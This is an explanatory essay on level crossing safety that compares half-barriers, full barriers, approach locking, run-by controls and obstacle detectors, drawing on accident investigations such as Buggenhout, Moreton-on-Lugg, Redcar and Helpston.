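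A barrier's large striped arm would have been harder for the Kerang driver to overlook than a lamp in low sun, but it would not have stopped a loaded lorry at 100 km/h. The Hixon inquiry regarded a half-barrier chiefly as a signal, comparing it to "a policeman's outstretched arm".

Drivers also fail to see barriers in time. In 1966 Dutch motorists and cyclists hit moving or closed barriers about 25 times per 100 automatic crossings and 23.5 times per 100 staffed crossings with full barriers. A few may have been trying to dodge a falling arm, but a driver who wants to go round a barrier will try not to hit it, so many of these people probably saw it too late.

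### Why the exit stays open

The open exit side matters most when a queue moves slowly off the crossing or a nervous driver hesitates on the rails. If that side also closed and nobody had checked that the crossing was clear, the driver could be shut in with a train 8 seconds away.

Some drivers steer round the end of the first half-barrier, cross the tracks on the wrong side of the road and swing back past the second. British officials in the 1960s called them zig-zaggers, and they were involved in five of the first eight collisions at Britain's automatic crossings. Gibbens noted that railways in Britain and abroad worried about zig-zaggers to an extent "amounting almost to an obsession", and had rejected some possible improvements for fear of encouraging them.

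The share of collisions in which drivers went round the barriers varies from country to country. At Dutch automatic crossings in 1966, they did so in only 3 of the 20 collisions with trains, and the same number involved broken-down vehicles. In two more, drivers went straight through a lowered arm. The difference between countries could be partly chance, since the numbers are so small, and the Dutch public had also had longer to get used to the barriers.

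Neither figure shows whether the open exit does more good than harm, because drivers who escape through it do not appear in the statistics.

### The minibus at Buggenhout

Belgium has had to defend leaving the exit side of half-barrier crossings open after one of its worst crossing accidents. At about 8:08 am on 26 May 2026, a passenger train hit a school minibus on a half-barrier crossing in Buggenhout, East Flanders. Two pupils aged 12 and 15, the driver and an adult escort died. The other five pupils were injured.

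A minibus drove onto a Belgian level crossing when the lights were red and the barriers had been down for some time, according to a spokesman for Infrabel, which manages the country's railway infrastructure (Hess, 2026, *'One of the worst accidents' at Belgian level crossing*). The train was slowing for the station but still travelling at 90 km/h, and its driver braked too late to stop. Infrabel did not know why the minibus had entered the crossing.

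The infrastructure manager defended the design the same week. In The Brussels Times' *Tragedy in Belgium as school minibus hit by train* (2026), another Infrabel spokesman, Frédéric Petit, said that the best level crossing has two half-barriers, lights and an audible warning, possibly with additions. Barriers across the full width would leave no escape route for anyone caught between them. A local train driver, who had already warned the authorities that this crossing was dangerous, repeated his call to close it.

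The train driver's proposal avoids Infrabel's objection, because removing a crossing also removes the risk of trapping someone on it. Petit's argument is strong against barriers that close the exit automatically without any check, but weaker against full barriers in general, because a railway can delay the exit barriers, have a signaller check the crossing or install a detector. A trapped driver can also usually break through such a light arm, although many people would hesitate to do it.

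Infrabel added that the last accident at this crossing had been in 2007. Belgium has almost 1,600 crossings and had about 20 accidents at them in 2025, so an average crossing would have one every 80 years. A gap of 19 years would therefore be unsurprising even at a fairly dangerous crossing.

The official investigators have not said why the minibus entered the crossing. The Rail Accident and Incident Investigation Unit's *School minibus hit by a train* (2026), a bulletin dated 29 May, states that the minibus turned left from Kerkhofstraat onto the crossing and that the investigation will look for contributing, organisational and systemic factors. The Brussels Times mentioned sun glare and habit as possibilities, but neither is a finding. BRF's *Busunglück von Buggenhout* (2026) reports that the family of the 15-year-old planned to file a criminal complaint against persons unknown because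 they wanted to learn what had happened.

Buggenhout can't settle the argument over half-barriers until the investigators report. If the driver never noticed the red lights, larger or better-placed signals might have helped. If he saw them and drove round the arm, a full barrier or a central divider would have been in his way.

### What it is worth to close the gap

American regulators have estimated the effectiveness of several ways to stop drivers from going round lowered half-barriers. They needed the estimates for quiet zones, stretches of line where a town does not want trains to sound their horns routinely and must usually make its crossings safer in return. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Approved Supplementary Safety Measures* (2016), Appendix A to Part 222 of the federal railroad safety rules, gives each measure an effectiveness rate, the share of collisions it should prevent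 compared with the same crossing without it.

| Measure | Effectiveness | Collisions left out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Upright panels along the centre of the road | 0.75 | 25 |
| Central kerb that vehicles can't drive over | 0.80 | 20 |
| Four-quadrant gates that stay open for detected vehicles | 0.77 | 23 |
| Four-quadrant gates without detection | 0.82 | 18 |
| Gates across the whole of a one-way street | 0.82 | 18 |
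| Four-quadrant gates plus a central divider of at least 60 feet | 0.92 | 8 |
| Closing the road | 1.00 | 0 |

"Four-quadrant gates" is the American term for full barriers, which have a gate on the entry and exit sides of both approaches. For the combination rated 0.92, the regulation says "traffic of at least 60 feet", and the Texas Department of Transportation's *Supplementary Safety Measures (SSMs)* repeats the wording. This makes sense only if "traffic" means medians, the central dividers in the table.

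Holding the exit gate open lowers the effectiveness value from 0.82 to 0.77, so 23 of every 100 collisions remain instead of 18, an increase of 28%. The agency explains that detectors keep the exit gate up while a vehicle is on the crossing, so motorists may learn to delay the gate by driving into the opposite lane just after an oncoming car has crossed. Others who see the raised gate may follow them. As with half-barriers, though on a smaller scale, leaving an escape route also gives drivers a way around the barrier.

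The agency warns against reading the lower figure as proof that detection makes a crossing less safe. Holding the gate open may still be advisable where a nearby junction makes traffic back up over the rails, and the Federal Railroad Administration elsewhere calls four-quadrant gates with detection an excellent solution if closure or a bridge isn't possible. With a central divider, the value is 0.92 whether or not the gates have detectors. Drivers who can't get into the opposite lane can't exploit a raised gate.

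These rates are planning values that the agency expected to adjust as more data came in, so a five-point gap between two kinds of gate is less certain than the much larger gap between any of these measures and none. The 75% for panels is slightly below the 80% from North Carolina that the agency had used earlier. By the same regulation's estimate, the train's horn prevents 40% of collisions at gated crossings, so panels alone should more than make up for not sounding it.

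The central divider also addresses part of Infrabel's objection. It leaves the exit side open, so nobody is shut in, yet it makes the open lane hard to reach from the approach. It is nearly as effective as four-quadrant gates and has no moving parts.

A divider needs space. The American rule requires it to run at least 100 feet back from the gate, or 60 feet if there is a junction within that distance, and any junction nearer than 60 feet has to close or move. Otherwise, drivers could turn in behind the divider and reach the open lane from the side. At Buggenhout the minibus turned onto the crossing from a side street. If that junction is within 60 feet of the barrier, building a divider to the American rule would also mean closing or moving the junction, which would cost far more than the divider.

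## Full barriers and the signaller who forgets

Full barriers stop drivers from steering round them, but at many British crossings they depend on a signaller to check that nobody is still on the rails and to open the road again afterwards. RAIB's *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (2020) cites reliability above 99% for typical signalling tasks, though it adds that outside pressures can multiply the errors many times. At a crossing that closes 100 times a day, a signaller who opens the barriers at the right moment 9,999 times out of 10,000 would still get it wrong about once every 100 days, so the interlocking has to make those errors harmless.

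### Two calls about sheep

The crossing at Moreton-on-Lugg, near Hereford, has full barriers and a signal box beside it. On the morning of 16 January 2010 the signaller was alone in the box, where he had worked for almost 19 years. RAIB's *Fatal accident at Moreton-on-Lugg, near Hereford, 16 January 2010* (2011) reconstructs the next few minutes from telephone recordings, signalling data and cameras on the train.

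At 10:23 a man telephoned from a user-worked crossing a little over two miles up the line and asked to take sheep across. A passenger train from Manchester was on its way, so the signaller refused and asked him to call back once it had passed. He noted the call in a logbook and left the book open at the south end of the box. At 10:26:39 an alarm sounded for the approaching train, and he closed the crossing and cleared the signals.

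The man rang again at 10:27:30 and mentioned that the train had gone, meaning it had passed the farm crossing. By then another train was due from the opposite direction. The signaller looked it up on a computer while the two men discussed whether the sheep could get over in four minutes. The caller decided to wait. The signaller could recall at most one earlier request to move animals there in his career, so he had to think about which rules applied. He also had to work out how to record a second refusal on a form with a single column for refusals.

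He then walked to the south end of the box to check the logbook. From there he saw lowered barriers and waiting cars, and thought he could hear engines revving. He concluded that the train must have passed during the call and that he had forgotten to open the road.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:28:26 | The second call ends |
| 10:28:42 | The signaller starts to put the signals back |
| 10:28:46 | The protecting signal changes to red, about nine seconds before the train reaches it |
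| 10:28:50 | The barriers start to rise |
| 10:28:53 | The first car moves forward |
| 10:28:57 | The barriers are nearly vertical, and the signaller sees the train at about this time |
| 10:28:59 | The train hits the car at 58 mph |

The passenger in the car died, and her husband, who was driving, suffered serious injuries. A second car ran into the side of the train. The signaller had pressed the button to lower the barriers as soon as he saw the train, but they take 14 seconds to start coming down.

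The train driver braked when the signal changed. Assuming the train was travelling at the 85 mph limit, it slowed by 27 mph in 13 seconds, a deceleration of about 0.9 m/s², which is normal for a full service brake. At that rate, it would have needed more than 40 seconds to stop. RAIB concluded that using the emergency brake at once would probably not have prevented the collision.

In HSE's terms the signaller first had a lapse, because he stopped following the train and never went back to it. The lapse led to a mistake, because he then opened the road on purpose, believing the train had gone. He could have checked the instrument above his levers, which still showed a train on the line, or the lamps on the track diagram, which marked its approach. But he normally watched these from in front of the levers, and he was now at the other end of the box with a queue of cars in view. He had reason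 to hurry, because impatient drivers at this crossing had hooted and sworn at him before and the rules made raised barriers the normal position.

Lack of skill is a poor explanation for the signaller losing track of the train. His previous manager had described him as a good signaller, and RAIB found 12 other incidents in the previous ten years in which signallers or crossing keepers had made errors, all at crossings with gates. In most cases, they had forgotten the train or thought it had passed.

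### Approach locking

Moreton-on-Lugg did have an interlocking. The signaller could raise the barriers only when the protecting signal was at red. He put the signal back to red, as he did after every train, and this enabled the barrier button. The interlocking checked only the signal's current position, so it let him raise the barriers even though the train driver had already seen the signal at proceed and was too close to stop.

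Approach locking closes this gap. Step by step, it works as follows.

1. The signaller closes the crossing and clears the protecting signal. The barriers are now locked down.
2. The signaller may put the signal back to red at any moment, and it changes immediately. The barriers stay locked.
3. The lock releases only when one of these conditions is met:
   - the equipment detects that the train has passed the signal, after which other locking holds the barriers until the train is over the crossing;
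   - a preset time has run out, long enough to be reasonably sure that any approaching train has stopped at or before the signal;
   - the equipment proves that no train is approaching.
4. The signaller can raise the barriers.

At Moreton-on-Lugg this sequence would have kept the road closed. When the signaller pressed the button, the approaching train had not yet reached the signal, which had changed only about four seconds earlier. At 10:28:55 the train would have passed the signal and the other locking would have taken over.

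The preset time has to be longer than the slowest likely stop. A train braking at 1 m/s² from 90 mph takes 40 seconds to stop. At Craven Arms, further north on the same railway, the main line has a 90 mph limit and the timer on one signal runs for 70 seconds, which leaves half a minute for weak brakes or slippery rails. A signaller who puts that signal back by accident or to change a train's route must wait the full 70 seconds while the queue at the crossing grows.

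British Rail had converted Moreton-on-Lugg from gates to barriers in the mid-1970s, and RAIB found no government rule requiring approach locking at the time. An internal British Rail document of 1985 required it, but not at existing crossings. From 1996 an industry standard required it in new signalling, and engineers had to consider it whenever they altered an existing scheme.

Network Rail could have added approach locking when it replaced the barrier machinery in 2009. An early design included it, but the engineers then decided to leave it out and to do a risk assessment to support that decision. As costs rose, the company switched to a "partial renewal", which replaced the barriers but kept the old control circuits. A job of that size did not require anyone to consider approach locking, so nobody did the assessment. Network Rail's risk model, which rated the crossing as low risk, did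 not include signallers' errors.

A sensible argument for the cheaper job was that it let Network Rail replace more of its unreliable barriers, which also cause danger. RAIB accepted that a proper assessment might have rejected approach locking as too expensive, but Network Rail never put a value on the safety it was giving up.

After the accident, Network Rail looked for crossings with the same gap. RAIB's report gives a total of 54 crossings with signaller-controlled barriers. A later review found 119 sites interlocked with the signals but without approach locking, according to O'Doherty (2012), writing for the rail regulator. The larger number presumably includes crossings with gates. Network Rail gave 44 of the 119 sites high priority and promised to finish them by the end of March 2012, but in February it expected to finish only 20 by then and the rest by July.

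### A red signal taken for a fault

Approach locking would have made no difference at Redcar, on the coast of north-east England, because the gates were already open when the signaller's error mattered. RAIB's *Passenger train collision with a road vehicle at Redcar level crossing* (2025) describes an unusual layout in which the signal box controls two crossings 600 metres apart and one signal protects both for trains from the east. Church Lane has ordinary barriers, which the signaller watches on a screen at the signalling panel. Redcar crossing, beside the box, has gates that slide sideways across the road. The signaller can see it only by leaving the panel and walking to the end window.

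On 1 May 2024, after a train had passed, the signaller saw a queue at Redcar crossing and opened the gates to let it clear, as signallers there often did. Church Lane stayed closed for the next train. A colleague then phoned to ask for a number, and the signaller rang back with it. By the time the signaller returned to the next train, they had forgotten the gates were open.

The signal would not clear because the interlocking had detected the open gates. A red lamp on the panel should have shown the signaller that the signal was at red, but its bulb had just failed. Faced with a blank panel and a control that did nothing, the signaller concluded that the equipment had broken down. The screen showed Church Lane closed, and because signallers usually closed that crossing second, this may have strengthened the signaller's belief that both crossings were shut.

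The train stopped at the signal, about 650 metres from Redcar crossing. Its driver called the signaller and, when asked, said the signal was red. The signaller then authorised the train to pass it. Railways need this procedure because signals sometimes fail. Under the Rule Book, the signaller must first make sure that any controlled crossing ahead is closed. The signaller must also tell the driver to approach every such crossing at caution, meaning slowly enough to stop short of any obstruction, but here the signaller mentioned only Church Lane.

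The driver passed Church Lane at 10 mph, sped up to 30 mph and was coasting at 23 mph when the train hit a car on Redcar crossing. The car driver, who had seen open gates and unlit signals, suffered broken ribs and bruising. A train needs about 53 metres to stop from 23 mph, so the train driver would have had to see the open gates from further away than that. This was difficult because sliding gates don't stand upright when open, and no traffic was crossing. RAIB thought a train driver could have checked the gates only at very low speed, perhaps walking pace.

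Several things pushed the signaller towards letting the train go. Three weeks earlier a manager had emailed to ask about a two-minute delay, the signaller's first such message. The signaller also had to deal with the stuck signal, the call to report it and the waiting driver all at once. RAIB had already described a similar sequence in 2015 at Tinsley's crossing in Lincolnshire. The signaller there was busy with an equipment failure at another crossing and sent a train past a red signal without lowering the barriers. An approaching car stopped when the road lights came on just before the train arrived.

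Retraining had been the main response to the Redcar signaller's earlier errors. In September 2022, at a different signal box, the signaller had sent a train past a red signal without confirming that the line was clear. Support plans and extra monitoring followed. After another error in October 2023, Network Rail took the signaller off duty until they had passed the rules tests in January 2024. The collision happened less than four months later. A test can confirm that someone knows the rules, but at Redcar the signaller forgot that the gates were open and did not think the situation unusual enough to get out the checklist. The signaller later faced disciplinary and judicial proceedings.

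### What run-by controls can add

Run-by controls, also called overrun protection, turn the road lights to flashing red if a train passes the protecting signal while the road is open. The lights work whatever the signaller believes, and also when a train driver passes a red signal by mistake. But they are only a warning, which road users must see in time.

That warning lasts as long as the train takes to travel from the signal to the crossing. At Moreton-on-Lugg this was about four seconds. The car had begun to move before the train reached the signal, and its driver was probably too far forward to see the lights. RAIB therefore thought run-by controls were unlikely to have saved the passenger. At Redcar the train started from a standstill and took roughly a minute to reach the crossing. RAIB concluded that flashing lights would almost certainly have kept the car off the rails.

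Redcar had no run-by controls because its signalling dated from the early 1970s, when standards did not require them. Network Rail considered adding them when it installed the sliding gates in 2016, but it planned to replace all the signalling in 2022 and decided the work was not worthwhile for six years. It later dropped that plan, and the temporary arrangement stayed.

Network Rail was already looking for crossings with this weakness when the accident happened. In November 2023 it ordered a national check, partly because of a near miss in August 2017 at Magdalen Road in Cambridgeshire, where a signaller had also sent a train past a red signal towards an open crossing. The route that includes Redcar reviewed 161 crossings and found 102 below current standards, of which 36 had no run-by controls at all. It reviewed Redcar six weeks after the collision. Network Rail could now add run-by controls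 there during work to extend the life of the signalling.

### Three seconds at Helpston

At Helpston, near Peterborough, the barriers cross six railway lines. The East Coast Main Line runs on one side of the signal box and the lines to Stamford on the other, so a signaller looking out of the windows on one side cannot see trains on the other. RAIB's *Near miss at Helpston manually controlled barrier level crossing, 21 October 2025* (2026) gives the times.

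The signaller closed the crossing for two fast passenger trains on the main line and a freight train on the Stamford side. The second passenger train had cleared the crossing by 08:15:53. At 08:16:04 the signaller looked towards the main line, forgot the freight train and tried to raise the barriers. They stayed down because the interlocking had detected the freight train. The barriers had failed recently, so the signaller assumed they had failed again. At 08:16:07 the signaller used the override, and two seconds later the barriers began to rise.

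The freight train was on the crossing when the road lights went out and the barriers were fully raised. A waiting car had started to move, though witnesses disagreed about how far. Nobody was hurt. The signaller saw the train only after looking in the other direction.

Signallers call this override a sealed release. At Helpston it is a plunger in a hole in the control box, which a paper seal should cover. The signaller must switch the crossing to manual, break the seal, and press the plunger and the barrier-raising button together, which takes both hands. The Rule Book permits this only when failed track equipment or a broken-down train has locked the barriers down. If a train has broken down, its driver must confirm it won't move. The signaller must also make sure the line is clear and the signals are at red, and must report each use afterwards.

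Very little of this was still in force in October 2025. The seal had been broken since 4 July, and nobody had asked for a new one. The plunger had been pressed 183 times since mid-February, about three times every four days, nearly always by this signaller. Some of these were repeated presses to raise the barriers once, so it was used on fewer than 183 occasions.

The habit started during engineering work, when the line is closed but machines and works trains still move along it. At Helpston, these could leave the barriers locked down. According to witnesses, the only alternative to the override was to raise and lower each barrier with a hand pump, which did not operate the road lights or the alarm. The override was quicker and, for road users, arguably safer. Signallers taught it to newcomers, including the one involved in October. But no local instruction mentioned it and managers did not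 know about it, so nobody distinguished between using it on a closed railway and using it with trains running.

Each harmless use also made the next one easier. Barriers can stay locked because the equipment has failed or because the signaller is about to open the road in front of a train, and the two cases look the same. At Moreton-on-Lugg the old barriers had failed more than five times a year on average. Suppose faults lock the barriers down five times a year, and the signaller tries to open the road in front of a train once in ten years. Then 50 out of 51 lockings are due to faults, and a signaller who always assumes a fault will nearly always be right. If better equipment cuts the faults to one every two years, they cause only five out of six lockings. Assuming a fault is then more than eight times as likely to be wrong, and a signaller used to the old barriers has no way of noticing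 the change.

Staff had developed a similar habit at Craven Arms, where a switch outside the signal box lets them work the barriers without the interlocking. On 22 July 2024, a train that measures track condition needed a different route from the one already set (RAIB, *Near miss between a train and heavy goods vehicle near Craven Arms*, 2024). The signaller put the signal back to red, and the 70-second timer kept the barriers locked. Traffic was building up, so the signaller went outside and used the switch to open the road.

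This was fairly safe at first, because the train was standing at the signal and its driver had agreed not to move. The signaller closed the crossing from inside, had more trouble with a lever, and went out to raise the barriers a second time. Back in the box, the signaller hurried to set an unfamiliar route and forgot that the road was open. Because the switch bypassed the interlocking, the lever that normally proves the crossing closed was still in the closed position, and the signal cleared. A lorry got off the crossing about two seconds before the train arrived. The crossing's run-by controls worked, but the lorry's cab was already past the lights.

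The key to the switch should have been in a locked box with a glass front, so that anyone who took it would leave broken glass, but the box was not locked. People had opened the door to the switch 359 times since November 2021, about once every three days. Maintenance staff accounted for some of these, but witnesses confirmed that signallers routinely used the switch. Local instructions allowed signallers to use it during a failure, but their managers said this was forbidden.

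### Permission by telephone at Nordan Farm

The user-worked crossing at Nordan Farm in Herefordshire had no interlocking to prevent a signaller's mistake. Between 10:03 and 10:37 on 22 May 2025, a farm business repeatedly rang Woofferton signal box for permission to take a tractor and trailer across. Woofferton normally received only about 47 such requests in 11 months. RAIB counted around 20 extra calls in 35 minutes, to and from the farm and the next signal box at Leominster.

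The Woofferton signaller used signal protection for the first five crossings, holding the signals on each side at red and putting a reminder on the lever so that nobody would clear them. This protection is compulsory for large, low or slow-moving vehicles, but the rules for these crossings did not define such vehicles. The more experienced Leominster signaller asked why it was necessary for a crossing that took one minute, and said they used it only for crossings of three minutes or more. The Woofferton signaller decided to stop using it.

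A passenger train passed Woofferton at about 10:34, and the signaller recorded it. Nordan Farm is 4.65 miles down the line, a little over three minutes away at 83 mph. At 10:37 someone at the farm rang for permission to cross for the sixth time, and the signaller agreed within seconds without looking at the instrument that showed a train on the line. The train hit the trailer at 80 mph and pushed it 540 metres. Six passengers and a member of staff had minor injuries.

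The signaller had slept for no more than four and a half hours after a family emergency, and was probably relying on a mental picture of where the trains were. Signal protection would not have stopped this train, which had already passed the signal. But calling Leominster to arrange it might have led one of the signallers to notice the train in time to send an emergency radio call. The five earlier requests had therefore included a useful pause, which was lost because of a reasonable question about efficiency.

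Network Rail had considered miniature stop lights for the crossing. The local manager found them worth their cost but rejected them because so few people used the crossing. The low average hid the fact that the risk was concentrated in a few days. Network Rail assumed no use for 99% of the year and 10 to 20 crossings a day for the rest. At 15 a day, that averages 0.15 a day over the year, so on a busy day the signaller has a hundred times the average number of decisions to make, and makes them in a hurry.

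Immediately afterwards, the railway told local signallers to treat every tractor and trailer as a large vehicle. It later wrote to farmers asking them to give notice of intensive use. These measures restore the pause and may let managers arrange extra help, but the decision still depends on one person's knowledge of where the trains are.

### Why the safeguard gives way to the person it stopped

The table compares the five cases.

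| Crossing | What the signaller believed | What the equipment did | How the road came to be open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreton-on-Lugg | The train had gone | Locked the barriers until the signal was at red | The signaller put the signal to red |
| Redcar | The gates were closed and the signal had failed | Held the signal at red | The gates were already open, and the signaller authorised the train to pass the signal |
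| Craven Arms | The crossing was ready for the train | Had kept the barriers down on a timer | The signaller had raised them with the outside switch |
| Helpston | All three trains had gone and the barriers had failed | Kept the barriers down | The signaller used the sealed release |
| Nordan Farm | No train was near | Showed a train but blocked nothing | The signaller gave permission by telephone |

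Redcar, Helpston and Craven Arms have the same weakness. The interlocking blocks an error in normal working, but the person who made the error also decides whether to bypass the interlocking. If a signaller tries to open the road wrongly once in 1,000 times, and a second person would wrongly approve the override once in 100 times, the road opens in front of a train once in 100,000 times. But the signaller who has forgotten the train also judges whether the barriers are faulty. If that signaller uses the override half the time, the rate is once in 2,000, fifty times higher.

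Moreton-on-Lugg fits this less well. Its signaller followed the ordinary sequence and did not need to bypass anything, because the equipment had a gap. Nordan Farm relied on checks that the signaller could skip, and had no lock to bypass.

Adding another person does not help unless that person has different information and a reason to use it. At Redcar the signaller was on the telephone to the control office about the supposed fault both before and after sending the train forward. At Helpston the signaller's manager was in the box and may have been a distraction. At Nordan Farm the colleague's advice made matters worse. None of these people had the job of asking where the next train was or whether the gates were shut.

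### Keeping the override and making it harder to misuse

Removing the overrides would be a mistake, though it is the simplest response. Track equipment is built to register a train when it fails, so a single fault can lock the barriers down with no train nearby. Without an override, road users would have to wait until a technician arrived. If the barriers stick up instead, the signals stay at red and the trains are stranded. This happened at Moreton-on-Lugg in November 2009, and the repair took up to five hours. If the railway could not send trains past a red signal, passengers would be stuck for that long.

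People also bypass blocked crossings. Moreton-on-Lugg had 37 recorded cases of misuse in under five years, nearly all by drivers who ignored the lights while the crossing was working normally, and a closure lasting hours would tempt many more. Staff have other methods, such as the hand pump at Helpston, which opens the road without lights or alarms. Removing the plunger would have pushed staff towards a more dangerous override.

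A short delay on the plunger would have prevented the near miss at Helpston. The signaller used the plunger three seconds after the barriers stayed down. If it had taken effect only after a minute, the freight train would have passed over the crossing in full view of the signaller. A minute's delay matters little during a real failure, and it would apply the principle of the approach-locking timer to the override. A delay would not have helped at Redcar, where the gates had been open for about ten minutes and the signaller still had no doubt that they were closed.

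The signaller at Redcar needed to be asked a specific question that could be answered only by looking out of the window. The signal box already had cards listing what must be true before each train movement, and the card for this one included the closure of both crossings. The signaller thought the movement was too ordinary to need the card. Network Rail now requires the card every time a train passes a signal at red, which is an improvement, but the Rule Book had required the same check before. The new requirement would be stronger if the person at the control office had to ask the question and hear the answer before the train moved. The rule for sealed releases has the same weakness, because it tells signallers to inform the control office after they have used one.

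Better displays would also help. If a lamp beside the button distinguished an approaching train from a failed circuit, the signaller would not have to guess. But if the circuit failed by registering a train that wasn't there, the lamp would still show a train. RAIB asked Network Rail to study how the layout of Redcar signal box affects what the signaller knows about the gates, and to consider similar studies at other boxes where essential information is in more than one place.

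Training has a more limited role. RAIB's 2020 investigation recommended research into what experienced signallers know, so that Network Rail could teach it to the others. ORR closed that recommendation in 2025, according to Stewart (2025), but a closure is only modest evidence that the problem is solved. In February 2025 ORR had also closed a recommendation about large vehicles at telephone crossings, after Network Rail revised the signallers' prompt card. Three months later, the Woofferton signaller was using the revised card, which still did not define a large vehicle. The most useful lesson for signallers may be to treat a barrier that won't rise as a sign of a train until they have proved otherwise.

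Simon French, RAIB's chief inspector in 2020, said that as signallers took over larger areas, more track workers and crossing users were telephoning them on every shift. Approach locking and run-by controls are worth their cost partly because they don't add to signallers' workload. Where an override has to remain, the railway can monitor how often people use it. Equipment had recorded the 183 uses at Helpston and the 359 at Craven Arms, but managers learned of the habit only after a near miss. An automatic message to a manager each time would have exposed both practices within weeks. It would also have shown that Helpston's signallers needed a proper way to work the barriers during engineering work.

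## Letting machines do the looking

At some full-barrier crossings, an obstacle detector using radar and lasers, rather than the signaller, checks that the road is clear. The check runs at every closure, so a tired or busy signaller can no longer skip it or do it badly. But somebody still has to decide what counts as an obstacle, keep the sensors clean and deal with the train when the detector detects something on the crossing.

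### From the barriers to the signal

British crossings with obstacle detectors work as follows.

1. A train approaches, the road lights come on and the barriers close the whole width of the road.
2. Separate equipment confirms that the barriers are down.
3. The signalling system starts a scan of the area between the barriers.
4. If the radar and the laser detector both find the area clear, the protecting signal clears and the train can proceed.
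5. If either of them registers an object, the signal stays at red. The barriers rise and fall again to let out anyone who is trapped.
6. If the object is still there, an alarm sounds in the signal box and the signaller takes over.

Radar sends out radio waves and uses their echoes to measure an object's position and speed. LiDAR, a laser detector, does the same with pulses of near-infrared light, whose shorter wavelength can pick out smaller things. The radar is meant to detect vehicles and other objects large enough to damage a train, and the LiDAR is meant to detect people. The LiDAR can detect a nine-year-old standing, walking or lying on the crossing, according to the trade magazine Professional Security, but a toddler who has fallen over is harder to detect.

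The signal can clear only after the detector confirms that the crossing is empty, so a broken detector also holds the train at red. The signaller must then make sure that the crossing is clear and authorise the train to pass the signal, the kind of procedure that went wrong at Redcar.

The detector can also register an obstacle too late. On a fast line, the protecting signal has to clear well over half a minute before the train arrives, and in that time somebody can climb over a barrier or a lorry can crash through one. Even if the radar registered the obstacle and the signal went back to red, a train too close to stop would still reach the crossing, as happened at Moreton-on-Lugg. The detector mainly protects people who are already on the crossing when the barriers come down.

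### What each sensor misses

Engineers have tried many kinds of sensor, and Rail Engineer's *Obstacle detection for level crossings* describes the weaknesses of each.

| Sensor | How it detects an obstacle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Video camera | Software compares the picture pixel by pixel | Darkness and fog; may confuse a cardboard box with a small child |
| Thermal camera | Differences in temperature | Objects with no heat of their own, such as a loose trailer, though it usually picks these up too |
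| Microwave beams | An object weakens a beam across the crossing | Rain, condensation and changes in temperature |
| LiDAR | Reflected light | Fog droplets, and dirt on the glass |
| Induction loop in the road | Metal disturbs an electromagnetic field | Pedestrians, high-axled lorries and vehicles with little steel |
| Strain gauge in the road | Weight bends the surface | Small children |
| Ultrasonic sensor | Reflected sound | Black spots, and vandalism |
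| Radar | Reflected radio waves | Needs a second sensor for low objects in the first British version |

The article is most favourable to radar, and its author had help from IDS, an Italian company that makes radar detectors for crossings. IDS had delivered 49 of the more than 100 systems on order, with no false alarms reported. Without the number of closures, we can't calculate a false-alarm rate.

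An older Italian system used microwave beams and met Safety Integrity Level 4, the highest grade for safety equipment, which allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. But it was so sensitive to the weather that it was often out of service. Equipment can meet a strict safety standard by holding trains whenever there is doubt. The grade also covers only equipment failures, and a detector that is working properly can still miss an object its designers did not allow for.

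### Missed obstacles and false alarms

A detector can miss an obstacle, so that the signal clears for a train when somebody is on the rails, or it can raise a false alarm and hold a train at an empty crossing. The designers choose how strong an echo has to be before it counts as an obstacle. Raising this threshold prevents false alarms from objects such as wet newspapers, but the detector may then miss some small children.

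False alarms usually outnumber real ones, even with a good detector, because crossings are nearly always empty. Suppose a crossing closes 100 times a day and has a person or object on it at one closure in 10,000. That makes 36,500 closures and 3.65 real obstacles a year. The table gives invented results for one detector at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Obstacles missed | False alarms at empty crossings | False alarms per year | Real alarms per year | Years between misses |
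|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 365 | 3.6 | 274 |
| Middle | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 36 | 3.6 | 27 |
| High | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

At the middle threshold, the detector correctly reports 999 of every 1,000 empty crossings as clear, yet 91% of its alarms are false. Even at the high threshold, where it misses one obstacle in ten, just over half of its alarms are false. A railway that judged the detector by its share of correct alarms might choose the high threshold, the worst of the three settings.

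False alarms can also reduce safety by leading a signaller to dismiss a real one. Suppose that, after dozens of false alarms, a signaller at the middle threshold dismisses one in 50 real alarms and sends the train on. This would happen about once every 14 years (3.6 ÷ 50 = 0.072 a year), twice as often as the detector itself misses an obstacle. The signaller at Helpston reasoned similarly, because barriers that would not rise had usually meant a fault.

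Using two sensors, as the British crossings do, can reduce missed obstacles. If each sensor missed one obstacle in 100 and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same obstacle only once in 10,000. False alarms would roughly double, from one closure in 1,000 to two, because either sensor can hold the train. But the misses are probably related. The radar is there mainly to detect vehicles, so the pair may be hardly better than the LiDAR alone at detecting a child lying near the barrier.

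Snow has been a problem for the British detectors. Network Rail had fitted them at 93 crossings by February 2018, when Local Transport Today's *New level crossings ‘don’t work in snow’* (2018) reported that they could not distinguish roadside slush from real obstacles. A good detector should ignore falling snow, but a heap of slush lies still and may give a laser much the same echo as a person lying down. Raising the threshold enough to ignore slush might make the detector ignore the person as well. Professional Security had earlier reported plans to fit the LiDAR at more than 400 crossings over five years.

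Their safety record is harder to measure. ORR's figures for the ten years to March 2023 show one death and four vehicle collisions at all the less common types of crossing combined, including those with obstacle detectors. At the death rate for crossings that signallers watch on closed-circuit television, 93 crossings would average one death about every 12 years. Even a decade without a death would therefore be weak evidence that the detectors do better than signallers.

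### Cameras that recognise objects

Image recognition could ease the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Ordinary video software detects that something in the picture has changed but cannot identify it. For image recognition, developers train a neural network on many labelled pictures until it can sort new ones into categories such as "child" and "cardboard box". If it sorts them well, the railway can ignore boxes without missing more children. Fog and darkness still limit ordinary cameras, though thermal cameras or radar could work in some of those conditions.

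It is difficult to prove that such a system rarely misses anybody. If it detects all *n* test obstacles, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing a miss rate under one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 obstacles without a miss. The invented crossing above has 3.65 real obstacles a year, so 3,000 would take more than 800 years there, or about eight years across 100 such crossings. False alarms are much easier to test, because the same crossing has 3,000 empty closures in a month.

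Developers can fill the gap by staging obstacles, such as employees lying on the road or cars parked across the rails, but the tests will then include only situations that somebody thought of. For example, an umbrella alone should not stop a train, but an umbrella hiding a crouching person should, and a set of test pictures may include only the first. A miss rate from staged tests should therefore count as a best case until the system has worked for years at real crossings.

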